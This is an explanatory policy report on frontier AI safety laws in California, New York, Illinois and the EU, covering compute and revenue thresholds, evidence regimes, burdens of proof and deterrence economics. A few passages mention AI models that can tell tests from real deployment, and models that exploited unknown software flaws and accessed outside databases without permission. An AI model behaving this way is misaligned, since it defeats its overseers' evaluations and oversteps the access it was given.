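# Legal thresholds for AI safety duties and the evidence needed to enforce them

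## What a legal threshold does and who can check it

Since 2024 the European Union and three US states have passed safety laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets a threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies that cross it, not to their smaller competitors. Such duties include publishing a safety plan or, in Illinois, paying for a yearly audit.

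A legal threshold determines which AI developers a law covers. California's Senate Bill 53, which an online archive of AI policy reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold by the amount of computation used in training. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning, and anyone who has begun training and intends to pass that figure. The company's engineers know the number because they have to budget for it, and a data centre that rents them the chips could estimate it. A state official or an injured member of the public usually could not, and the act gives no agency the power to inspect the company. Two laws with the same threshold can therefore work quite differently, depending on who may find out that a company has crossed it.

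### The main laws

Five measures come up throughout the debate:

- California SB 1047 was State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at a frontier AI law; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- California SB 53, Wiener's much narrower successor, relies mainly on disclosure by developers; Newsom signed it in September 2025.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December.
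- Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out.
- The EU AI Act of 2024 reaches more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, and it gives a public regulator powers over the companies that make them.

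After his veto, Newsom convened a group of academics to advise on next steps, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out their recommendations. The states have since moved closer together on what counts as a catastrophe. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* opens its definition of catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's. They agree much less on who should do the checking. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the first version of RAISE and a July 2025 version of SB 53 both included a duty to bring in outside evaluators, which legislators removed before signature. Illinois kept the duty, but it starts only in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier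 AI* (2026).

### Three kinds of threshold

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Newsom's advisers Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare some quantity with a fixed value, and give more scrutiny to whoever is above it. Frontier AI laws make that comparison for different purposes, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish those purposes.

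A *scope threshold* decides which developers or models a law covers. California's compute figure is one. A legislature could instead use the size of the company, the model's test scores or its number of users, but all of these measures become available at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training starts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and nobody knows the number of users until after release. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, this timing limits what a law can require. A developer who learns after release that the law covers its model can hardly follow rules for choosing training data.

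A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers a duty. For instance, if a model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, its developer might have to add safeguards before releasing it. SB 53 lets each large developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but requires it to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses them. An outsider who wants to check compliance then has to find out both whether the model reached the threshold and whether the developer set the threshold at a sensible level.

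A *harm threshold* is an amount of death, injury or damage. SB 53 uses one to define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to casualties above a set number, or property losses above a set sum, in a single incident. The developer has to forecast this risk before any harm has occurred. The act also requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Actual harm like this is easier to observe than a risk of harm, although evidence of the model's role may appear only in the developer's own logs.

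All of these thresholds are crude. Risk rises gradually, so a model just below the compute threshold is hardly safer than one just above it. Legislators also tend to pick quantities that someone can count, whether or not those quantities closely track the danger.

### Evaluations, audits and the rules of proof

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester might put virology questions to it, or see whether it can break into a simulated computer network. An *audit*, in the sense that matters for these laws, is an outside examination of whether a developer meets a law, a standard or its own safety framework. An auditor may rerun some evaluations, but may also read internal records, interview staff and check that the model on sale is the one the company tested. The two can come apart. A model may score alarmingly high on a weapons evaluation while its developer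 complies with every duty it has, and an audit may turn up a serious breach at a company whose model is harmless. (Usage varies: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, counts internal reviews and reviews of the model itself as audits too.)

*Discovery* is the pre-trial stage of a lawsuit in which a court can compel a party to hand over documents or data, or to testify. Separate rules on admissibility determine how much of this material a judge or jury may consider.

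The *burden of proof* determines which side must produce the evidence and persuade the court, and therefore which side loses when the evidence is missing. If a state has to prove that a company trained a model above the compute threshold and cannot get the training records, the company wins even if it did train such a model. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence has to be. Most civil cases in the United States use "preponderance of the evidence", which means the claim is more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a much higher standard, and criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

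One clause of SB 53 uses both ideas. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a danger must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that conduct the act forbids contributed to how the developer treated them. The developer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The developer has to meet the higher standard because it knows why it dismissed someone. The act has no matching provision that requires a developer to prove its model fell below the compute threshold.

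### Four ways of getting the evidence

An *evidence regime* is the set of rules on who may obtain information about a developer, when they may obtain it, and how firmly someone must prove a breach. Frontier AI laws use four such regimes.

| Regime | Who obtains the information | Before or after harm | What compels disclosure | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The developer, which publishes or files part of it | Mostly before | A duty to publish, with penalties for silence or false statements | The state, if it sues |
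| Independent audit | An outside auditor whom the developer hires | Before, at regular intervals | A duty to hire the auditor and open the records | The developer has to satisfy the auditor; the state must still prove a breach in court |
| Inspection | A public regulator | Before or after | A legal power to demand documents or access to the model | The regulator, unless the law presumes a fact against the developer |
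| Discovery | The opposing party in a lawsuit | Usually after | A court order | The plaintiff, who must usually justify the request for access as well |

The presumption in the third row is *rebuttable*, which means the law treats it as true until the other side disproves it. A legislature can use a rebuttable presumption to shift part of the burden of proof to the party that has the records.

If the company with the new model has passed the compute line and says nothing, an outsider under self-declaration sees no filing and cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law or has honestly concluded that the law does not apply. Bommasani and colleagues warn of this, citing an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope. The result was widespread "null compliance", and the rule may have failed to achieve its purpose.

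Audits can check whether companies above a scope threshold meet their duties, but they do little to establish which companies have crossed it. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the enrolled Illinois bill has rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. These rules should make it much harder for a covered company to misdescribe its safety practices. But the company hires the auditor, and it will do so only once it has accepted that the law covers it.

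A regulator with inspection powers can question a company that has stayed silent, if the regulator has some reason to suspect the company and has staff who can understand the answer. A plaintiff can too, but generally only after an injury. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a further obstacle for plaintiffs as a catch-22. The court wants to know why the plaintiff needs access to the system, but the plaintiff often cannot explain why without having seen it.

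Real laws mix these arrangements. SB 53 relies mostly on self-declaration, but the state's Attorney General, who alone can seek penalties under it, would do so by suing, and a lawsuit allows discovery. The act also protects employees who work on severe risks when they report concerns to the Attorney General, which gives the state a source of information that the company does not control. Federal officials get considerable access to models, but very little of it is compulsory. CSIS lists five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that have agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and the White House's June 2026 framework is also voluntary. Officials may learn a lot this way about the companies that take part, but they cannot use it to check a company that declines.

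### Why developers hold most of the evidence

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says secrecy can have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but can also hide bad practice. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing the public product does not always help either, because the leading companies use more capable systems internally than the ones they sell.

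Cen and colleagues reviewed past and current litigation over AI and other automated systems and listed seven things a challenger may lack: access to models, data, documentation and logs, as well as expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A plaintiff who wins a court order for the model may have no machine to run it on and no independent expert to examine it. The evidence can also disappear, as when a company updates or withdraws the version that caused the harm. Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often substitute for another, so a party without access to the model's inner workings might learn much the same from user logs, permission to query the model and enough computing power to do so at scale. If they are right, a law could give outsiders useful evidence without forcing companies to surrender their most sensitive assets.

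Even complete disclosure would have limits, because developers do not fully understand their models either. Pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and some models can now distinguish a test from real deployment. This hardly matters for a scope threshold, because the compute figure is in the developer's records and the difficulty is getting access to them. But a developer may not know whether its model meets a capability threshold.

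### The evidence dilemma

Legislators have to set these thresholds before the evidence is complete. Rules based on thin evidence may be ineffective or harmful, but AI may cause damage while legislators wait for conclusive evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Disagreements about frontier AI laws are often about whether acting too early or too late would be worse.

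The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, including cases where models exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. This weakens the case for waiting for more evidence on cyberattacks. It has much less bearing on biological weapons, where it is still hard to judge how far practical obstacles would hold back an attacker who had a model's help.

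The history of tobacco suggests that evidence does not improve just because time passes, though this way of putting the dilemma implies that it does. Bommasani and colleagues recount that independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and that the cigarette companies' own research agreed while the companies publicly stressed doubt. Lawsuits that ended in a 1998 settlement revealed what the companies knew. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI developers of the same motives, and many of those developers publish safety frameworks, which no tobacco company would have done. The comparison is still relevant to timing, because the tobacco companies' evidence stayed hidden for decades until somebody had the power to compel its release, and by then a great many smokers had died.

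SB 53 is one attempt to solve this problem. Its duties are light, and Singer and colleagues describe its purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, aiming for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

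## How the quality of evidence changes where the line should be drawn

Suppose a legislature imposes safety duties on any model that can give serious help with a biological weapon, but can identify such models only with an imperfect test. The test will sometimes give a harmless model a high score or a dangerous one a low score. The legislature has to choose the score at which the duties begin. If the test is poor, it might set that score low to avoid missing dangerous models, or high to avoid burdening companies on weak evidence. Either choice can be right, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

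### The best cut-off for a noisy test

Suppose safe models score 0 on a test on average and hazardous models score 1. Individual scores form a bell curve around each average, with the same standard deviation, s, which measures how noisy the test is. A share p of all models is hazardous. Covering a safe model wastes an amount C, such as the price of an unnecessary audit. Missing a hazardous model loses an amount L, which is the harm the duties would have prevented minus what the duties would have cost.

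Now lower the line very slightly. The law covers a few more safe models, at a cost of C each, and a few more hazardous ones, saving L each. As long as the savings are larger, the legislature should keep lowering the line. It should stop where

(1 − p) × C × (height of the safe curve) = p × L × (height of the hazardous curve).

For two bell curves of equal spread, the natural logarithm of the hazardous height divided by the safe height is (score − 0.5)/s². Putting that into the equation and solving for the score gives

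cut-off = 0.5 + s² ln[(1 − p)C / (pL)].

The 0.5 is the midpoint between the two averages. The logarithm is negative when the fraction in the brackets is below 1 and positive when it is above 1. The stakes therefore determine which way the line moves from the midpoint, and the noise determines how far. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) derives the same balance, without assuming bell curves, for decisions about future conduct such as licensing an activity or approving a drug. It compares the problem to a doctor's decision, based on a test result, about whether to treat a patient.

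The table applies the formula to an invented case in which one model in ten is hazardous (p = 0.1) and covering a safe model costs one unit (C = 1).

| Cost of a miss (L) | Noise (s) | Best cut-off | Hazardous models missed | Safe models covered | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 8% | 27% | 0.41 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.30 | 10% | 62% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 24% | 10% | 0.21 |
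| 5 | 1 | 1.09 | 53% | 14% | 0.39 |

When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, doubling the noise lowers the best line to −0.30, which is below the average score of a safe model. The law still catches about nine in ten hazardous models, but only by covering most of the safe ones too. If a miss is 5 times as bad, doubling the noise raises the best line instead. The law then misses more than half of the hazardous models, but this is still the best policy because a lower line would cover too many safe ones.

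The direction changes at L = 9. There are nine safe models for every hazardous one, so at that value the costs cancel and the line stays at 0.5 however noisy the test becomes. As the test gets closer to useless, the best policy approaches what the legislature would do without a test, which is to cover everyone if L is above 9 and no one if it is below.

Weak evidence can therefore make reasonable people disagree more about where to draw the line. With L at 20 and the noisier test, a legislator who thinks one model in ten is hazardous would draw it at −0.30. A colleague who agrees with her on everything except the share, which he puts at one in fifty, would draw it at 1.40. With a perfect test, their different estimates would give them no reason to disagree about the line.

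Moving the line reduces the damage from a bad test but does not remove it. With L at 20, the average loss per model is 0.41 with the better test and 0.75 with the worse one, even after the legislature has adjusted the line as well as it can. Covering every model without testing would bring the loss to 0.90. The better test is therefore worth up to 0.34 units per model, or about a third of the loss from burdening one safe developer. Averaging four independent tests would be enough to halve the noise, but it would not reduce an error that all four share, such as one caused by a weak method of drawing out what the model can do.

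The formula's most serious omission is that developers can influence their own scores. A developer usually runs the test or prepares the model for it, and often has a reason to want a low result. Suppose developers of hazardous models lower the models' average score from 1 to 0.7. With s at 0.5 and the line at 0.30, the share of these models that the law misses rises from 8% to 21%, and the regulator sees only reassuring results. A lower line would catch some of the additional missed models until developers adjusted again.

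The formula has other simplifications. Real models do not fall into two clean groups, the two groups' scores need not be equally noisy, and nobody knows p or L for frontier AI with any confidence. The formula therefore cannot supply the number to write into a statute, but it can show which way a line should move when the evidence gets worse and which assumption would have to change to reverse that answer.

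### Detection multiplied by penalty

Even a well-placed line does little if developers lose nothing by ignoring it. The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted as Becker (1974). In this account, a person breaks the law when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would earn elsewhere. For someone who is indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the penalty, so a 1% chance of a $100 million fine deters as well as a 50% chance of a $2 million fine.

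Becker concluded that a state facing risk-neutral offenders could save money by catching very few of them and fining those few enormously, because detection costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. He mentions one obstacle, which is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. A more immediate obstacle for AI is that the statutes cap the fines.

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Governor Hochul's office announced the same limits for New York when she signed the RAISE Act. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million.

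To compare them, imagine a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion that would save $2 million by ignoring one duty. (The table treats a euro as a dollar, and "chance" means the chance that the state both discovers the breach and proves it.)

| Law | Highest fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance | Expected fine at a 60% chance | Chance needed to outweigh the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California; Illinois and New York, first violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.6 million | Certainty would not be enough |
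| Illinois and New York, later violation | $3 million | $0.3 million | $1.8 million | 67% |
| European Union | $300 million | $30 million | $180 million | 0.7% |

The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of proof, so better evidence raises it more where fines are high. Raising the chance of proof from 10% to 60% adds $150 million to the expected fine in the EU but only $500,000 in California, which a company of this size would barely notice. A state that keeps its present cap and spends heavily on detection will get little extra deterrence from the fine itself.

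These are maximum fines, and real ones may be much lower. A developer could also be fined for several breaches. A larger omission from the calculation is what a developer might lose besides the fine, including customers, staff and goodwill among legislators. Kaplow suggests treating such losses as a reduction in what the offender gains from the act. If being caught in a false safety statement would cost this developer a $50 million contract, a 10% chance of exposure is an expected loss of $5 million, and the California fine hardly matters. Evidence would still be essential, because the developer would lose the contract only if outsiders found out about the false statement.

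It is less clear whether companies treat the chance of conviction and the severity of punishment as interchangeable. Becker cites studies of seven felonies across the American states, in which the number of offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his theory, this means offenders prefer risk. But the data concern crimes such as burglary and car theft, and a company with lawyers, insurers and a board may behave differently.

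### When regulation does better than liability

A developer may also have to pay the people it injures. Lawsuits can involve far larger sums than these fines, but a developer should expect to pay less than those sums because the victims may be unable to prove their case and the developer may not have the money.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. Its developer has $5 billion of assets. If victims could prove their case 10% of the time, expected liability would be

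0.001 × 0.10 × $5 billion = $0.5 million a year.

If better records raised their success rate to 60%, expected liability would be $3 million. Even certain proof would raise it only to $5 million, because the company can pay only half the damages. A developer that cared only about money would spend on safety as though the accident would cost $500 million or $3 billion, when it would cost $10 billion.

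Shavell (1983) built this effect into a general comparison in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Each party in the model can spend money on care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). (This p is unrelated to the share of hazardous models above.) The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the harm an accident would cause. Under liability, each party minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that it is sued and y is its assets. It therefore takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or can't pay in full. A party that could do more harm still takes more care, but only until the potential harm exceeds its assets.

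Regulation, by contrast, fails because the regulator in Shavell's model does not know how much harm each party could do. It therefore sets one standard for everyone, based on the average risk, which makes low-risk parties take too much care and lets high-risk parties take too little. Regulation is still better when lawsuits are unlikely, when the parties' assets are small compared with the harm, or when the parties are similar. Otherwise liability is better, because it leaves decisions about care to those who know the risk.

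In Shavell's numerical example, parties would cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best uniform standard requires $86.12 of care. He then tries three combinations of assets and chance of suit:

- With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, liability alone beats regulation alone. Using both is better still, with the standard lowered to $70.
- With $70,000 and 65%, liability alone again beats regulation alone, and the best standard alongside it is $76.
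- With $60,000 and 50%, regulation alone is best. The standard goes back to $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

A regulator can set a lower standard when liability works, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous parties do more than the standard requires. As that threat weakens, the standard has to rise. In the last case, the most dangerous party faces an effective liability of 30% of the harm it would cause (half of $60,000, divided by $100,000). The imaginary AI developer also faces 30%, even with victims proving their case 60% of the time. On these numbers, relying mainly on lawsuits to control catastrophic risk looks unwise.

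Several of Shavell's assumptions fit AI reasonably well. He observes that even a large firm can do more harm than it could pay for, and that people may not sue when harm is hard to trace or spread over many victims. The harm from a cyberattack carried out with a model's help could be both hard to trace and widely spread. A compute threshold can also fairly be called a uniform standard, since it applies the same duties to every model above it.

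His treatment of knowledge fits frontier AI less well. Parties in the basic model know exactly how much harm they could do, whereas frontier developers often do not know what their AI systems can do. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties don't, and the case for regulation becomes stronger if the parties underestimate the danger. This extension might describe a government with intelligence about would-be attackers, but it doesn't help much when neither the government nor the developer understands the AI system.

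Enforcement is the bigger difficulty. Shavell assumes that parties must meet the standard before they may operate, and he says that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change his analysis. For AI laws, it may change the analysis a great deal. If a state can't discover whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the standard is diluted for the same reason liability is. Poor evidence favours regulation over liability only if the regulator can find out more than a plaintiff could. A regulator with inspection powers probably can, but a state office that receives only what developers choose to publish may find out less than a plaintiff with a court order.

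Liability also costs less to administer than regulation, because courts become involved only after harm, while a regulator has to check everyone. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, counts administrative cost among the four factors that should decide between the two, along with knowledge of the risk, ability to pay and the chance of suit. Liability's cost advantage is probably small for frontier AI, because there are few developers to check and the harms in question are too large to wait for.

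### When nobody knows what a court will require

Shavell's argument for using both regulation and liability depends on some companies escaping suit or being unable to pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) reaches a similar result for companies that are always sued and can always pay. It studies negligence, under which a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law required. The problem in its model is that nobody knows beforehand how much care a court will demand.

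When a company is unsure of the legal standard, taking more care lowers the average cost of accidents and makes a court less likely to find that the company did too little. How much the company reduces its risk of liability depends on how uncertain the standard is. If it knows the standard fairly precisely, a little extra care makes it almost safe from liability, so it takes more care than is best for society. If the standard could be almost anything, a little extra care hardly changes the risk, so the company takes too little.

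The equations of Kolstad and colleagues give a rough dividing line between too much care and too little. Suppose a company's guesses about the court's standard form a bell curve centred on the right amount of care, measured in dollars spent. The company then spends too little if the standard deviation of those guesses is more than about 0.8 times the accident cost still expected at the right level of care. If that expected cost is $10 million, the threshold is about $8 million. A developer whose guesses have a standard deviation of $5 million will therefore overspend on safety testing, while one with a standard deviation of $20 million will underspend.

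In this model, a mandatory safety standard always leads the company to take more care, so it helps when the company would otherwise spend too little on safety and makes things worse when it would spend too much. Where the standard helps, the regulator should normally set it below the level of care that society wants. The minimum rules out the laxest standards a court might have applied, so the company expects a stricter one, and fear of liability then raises its care to the level society wants. The regulator should set the minimum at that level only if the company sees no chance that a court's standard would fall there, or if there is no real prospect of liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, treat the claim that regulation can correct the failings of negligence as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument.

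Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering in the 1980s as an example of great legal uncertainty, and frontier AI now seems at least as uncertain. Courts have had little opportunity to decide how much testing a careful developer should do before releasing a model that might help someone make a weapon. Under Kolstad and colleagues' model, this uncertainty supports having a safety standard. But it would be a mistake to use their model to justify a low standard, because it assumes that companies expect to be sued and can pay, and that the state enforces the standard with certainty. If the chance of proof is 10% and the company can pay only half the damages, liability can't be relied on to make the developer take the further precautions that a low standard doesn't require.

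In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach give another reason for combining liability with safety regulation: money cannot fully compensate for death or serious injury. This clearly applies to catastrophic AI risk. However, their analysis concerns activities where potential victims can affect their own exposure, and the public can do little to avoid a pandemic or a power grid failure.

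### How much proof the state should need

Every calculation so far has taken the chance of proving a breach as given, but a legislature can change it directly by changing the standard of proof. Kaplow argues that the usual civil standard, "more likely than not", has almost nothing to do with what would serve society best.

Suppose the law covered a model only if its score made it more likely than not to be hazardous. This is the cut-off formula with L equal to C, which treats missing a hazardous model as no worse than burdening a safe one. If one model in ten were hazardous, the cut-off would be 1.05 on the better test, missing 54% of hazardous models, and 2.70 on the noisier test, missing 96%. Because the rule ignores the stakes, it would miss just as many if the danger were a thousand times greater.

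So a legislature has good reason to avoid the ordinary civil standard when deciding which models need safety duties. Agencies that regulate future conduct seldom use it anyway. Kaplow points out that a drug regulator weighs how large the benefits and harms would be, not just whether the drug is more than 50% likely to be beneficial.

Punishing past conduct is a different problem, because companies adjust to the rule in advance. If the state needs less proof, it deters more harmful acts but also *chills* more harmless ones, as when a careful developer abandons a useful product for fear that a court will wrongly find the developer reckless. The right standard of proof depends on how many acts of each kind a small change in the standard would prevent, and on how much each kind matters. Earlier economic models, which left chilling out, set the standard to maximise the gap between the chance of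 punishing the guilty and the chance of punishing the innocent, as Kaplow explains in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. With the bell curves above, that would put the line at 0.5 regardless of the noise or the stakes.

Kaplow concludes that weak proof should be enough where the harm is extreme, companies would respond to the threat and little useful activity is at risk. He would require very strong proof where the reverse is true. US state AI laws may come close to his case for weaker proof, at least for simple duties such as filing a report. A fine of $1 million is unlikely to make a developer with more than $500 million in revenue abandon a good model, but such a small fine also limits how much deterrence the state can gain by making proof easier. European fines can deter much more harm but also discourage much more useful activity, so it matters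 more there if a regulator penalizes a compliant company or clears one that broke the law.

Kaplow warns that requiring more proof can increase the number of innocent parties punished. If regulators investigate only after an accident, a higher standard of proof weakens deterrence, more accidents follow, and each new investigation may end with the wrong company held liable. This seems less of a worry for frontier AI, because few companies could be responsible for a given model and the hard question is often whether the model contributed to the harm.

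His distinction between accuracy and the burden of proof is more useful here. Changing the burden of proof reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas more accurate evidence can reduce both. Requiring developers to keep dated records of training runs and test results would help the state catch a developer that lied and help an honest developer clear its name.

Kaplow deliberately says little about where the evidence comes from. In his model, a harmful or harmless act produces evidence, and the court decides whether it is strong enough. When only the developer has the training records, lowering the standard from "clear and convincing" to "more likely than not" would do little, since the state may have no evidence for the court to weigh. A direct remedy would be a rebuttable presumption that a model is above the compute line when its developer fails to produce records that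 the law requires.

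## What compute and revenue thresholds measure

A presumption of this kind works only if the developer and the state agree on what the records should show. They could easily disagree at present, because frontier AI laws differ on which computing operations count toward their thresholds, and some bills set thresholds in dollars instead.

### The thresholds in the main laws and bills

| Law or bill | Status | Compute threshold | Money threshold |
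|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25 operations; the European Commission can also designate a model below that | None |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Amendment signed March 2026; effective January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
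| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; effective January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, first text | Passed June 2025; since replaced | Above 10^26 | Compute cost must also exceed $100 million |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Above 10^26; a fine-tuned version counts as a new model above 3 × 10^25 | Compute cost must also exceed $100 million |
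| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending | None | At least $5 million of compute for one model, and more than $100 million in 12 months |

The California and Illinois rows are based on the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled bill. The EU and SB 1047 rows are based on the Institute for Law and AI's article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. New York lawmakers dropped the $100 million test and adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

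Michigan's bill defines a large developer by cost, not by number of operations. According to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's official analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a developer must meet two cost tests to qualify, one of them for a single model at market prices. The 12-month figure comes from a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The bill was not close to final approval in June 2026, according to CSIS.

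The revenue threshold also determines which frontier developers can be fined under the California and Illinois acts. Both acts require every frontier developer to report serious safety incidents, but their fines apply only to large ones. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the California act without risking a fine under it.

### Counting the operations

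Developers plan a training run around the number of parameters in the model (its weights) and the amount of training data, which they measure in tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

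training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters that it trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of the American one. To pass 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

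For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula should include only the parameters in use. An outsider who knew that a model had a trillion parameters, but not that it used only 50 billion per token, would overestimate its compute twentyfold.

Another way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. If 35,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days at 40% of top speed, they perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. At 30%, they perform 0.8 × 10^26, which is below it. The developer can get the real percentage from its logs, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run has to guess it.

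The law must also specify which operations count toward the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard, and published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. The EU total includes everything intended to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that an AI model writes). SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, but does not mention synthetic data.

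Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. A typical published estimate would count only pre-training, or 8 × 10^25. Under the plain words of SB 53, reinforcement learning also counts, and the total is 9.5 × 10^25, still below the law's threshold of 10^26. The EU method adds the synthetic data, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. The company would therefore be a frontier developer in California only if a court treated generating synthetic data as part of the training run.

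It can be unclear whether a compute threshold covers a company that builds on someone else's model. Suppose a start-up uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. California's SB 53 counts the original training, so the result is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, which seems to exclude the start-up. Illinois omits this wording about the person's own use, so whether the start-up is covered there is less certain. SB 1047 addressed fine-tuning explicitly, treating the result as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

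### Checking the developer's figure

Regulators mostly have to rely on the compute total that the developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the available technology, finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect undisclosed training runs.

Cloud providers' billing records are the most practical check today. A provider already logs which chips a customer rents and for how long, so an official with those records could repeat the hardware calculation above. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, and a developer may divide the work among several providers or use its own data centre.

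Other checks are less ready for use. Software that analyzes power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the training. Electricity use alone is a rough indicator of AI training, because climate simulations also draw a lot of power for long periods. Nvidia's H100 chip contains counters for arithmetic operations, but they are debugging tools with little protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

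For the next few years, a state that wants to check a developer's total compute will need the developer's logs or the cloud provider's bills.

### Cost, revenue and official designation

Training cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price of an hour. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour it costs $139 million, and at $1.40 it costs $97 million. SB 1047, which used the cost at the start of training, would have covered the model at the higher price but not at the lower one. As computing became cheaper, equally capable models would have steadily fallen outside the law.

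Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly covers a model if it passes either 10^26 operations or $100 million in cost. Falling prices could not exempt a model above the compute threshold, but a developer could bring a weaker model under the law by spending inefficiently.

The developer can estimate the cost of training beforehand and knows it precisely afterwards, as does any company that rented it the chips. A developer that owns its chips has no rental bill, so someone has to choose a market price for them. Outsiders' estimates can be far off. Researchers have put the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra between $70 million and $290 million, a range that includes the $100 million threshold.

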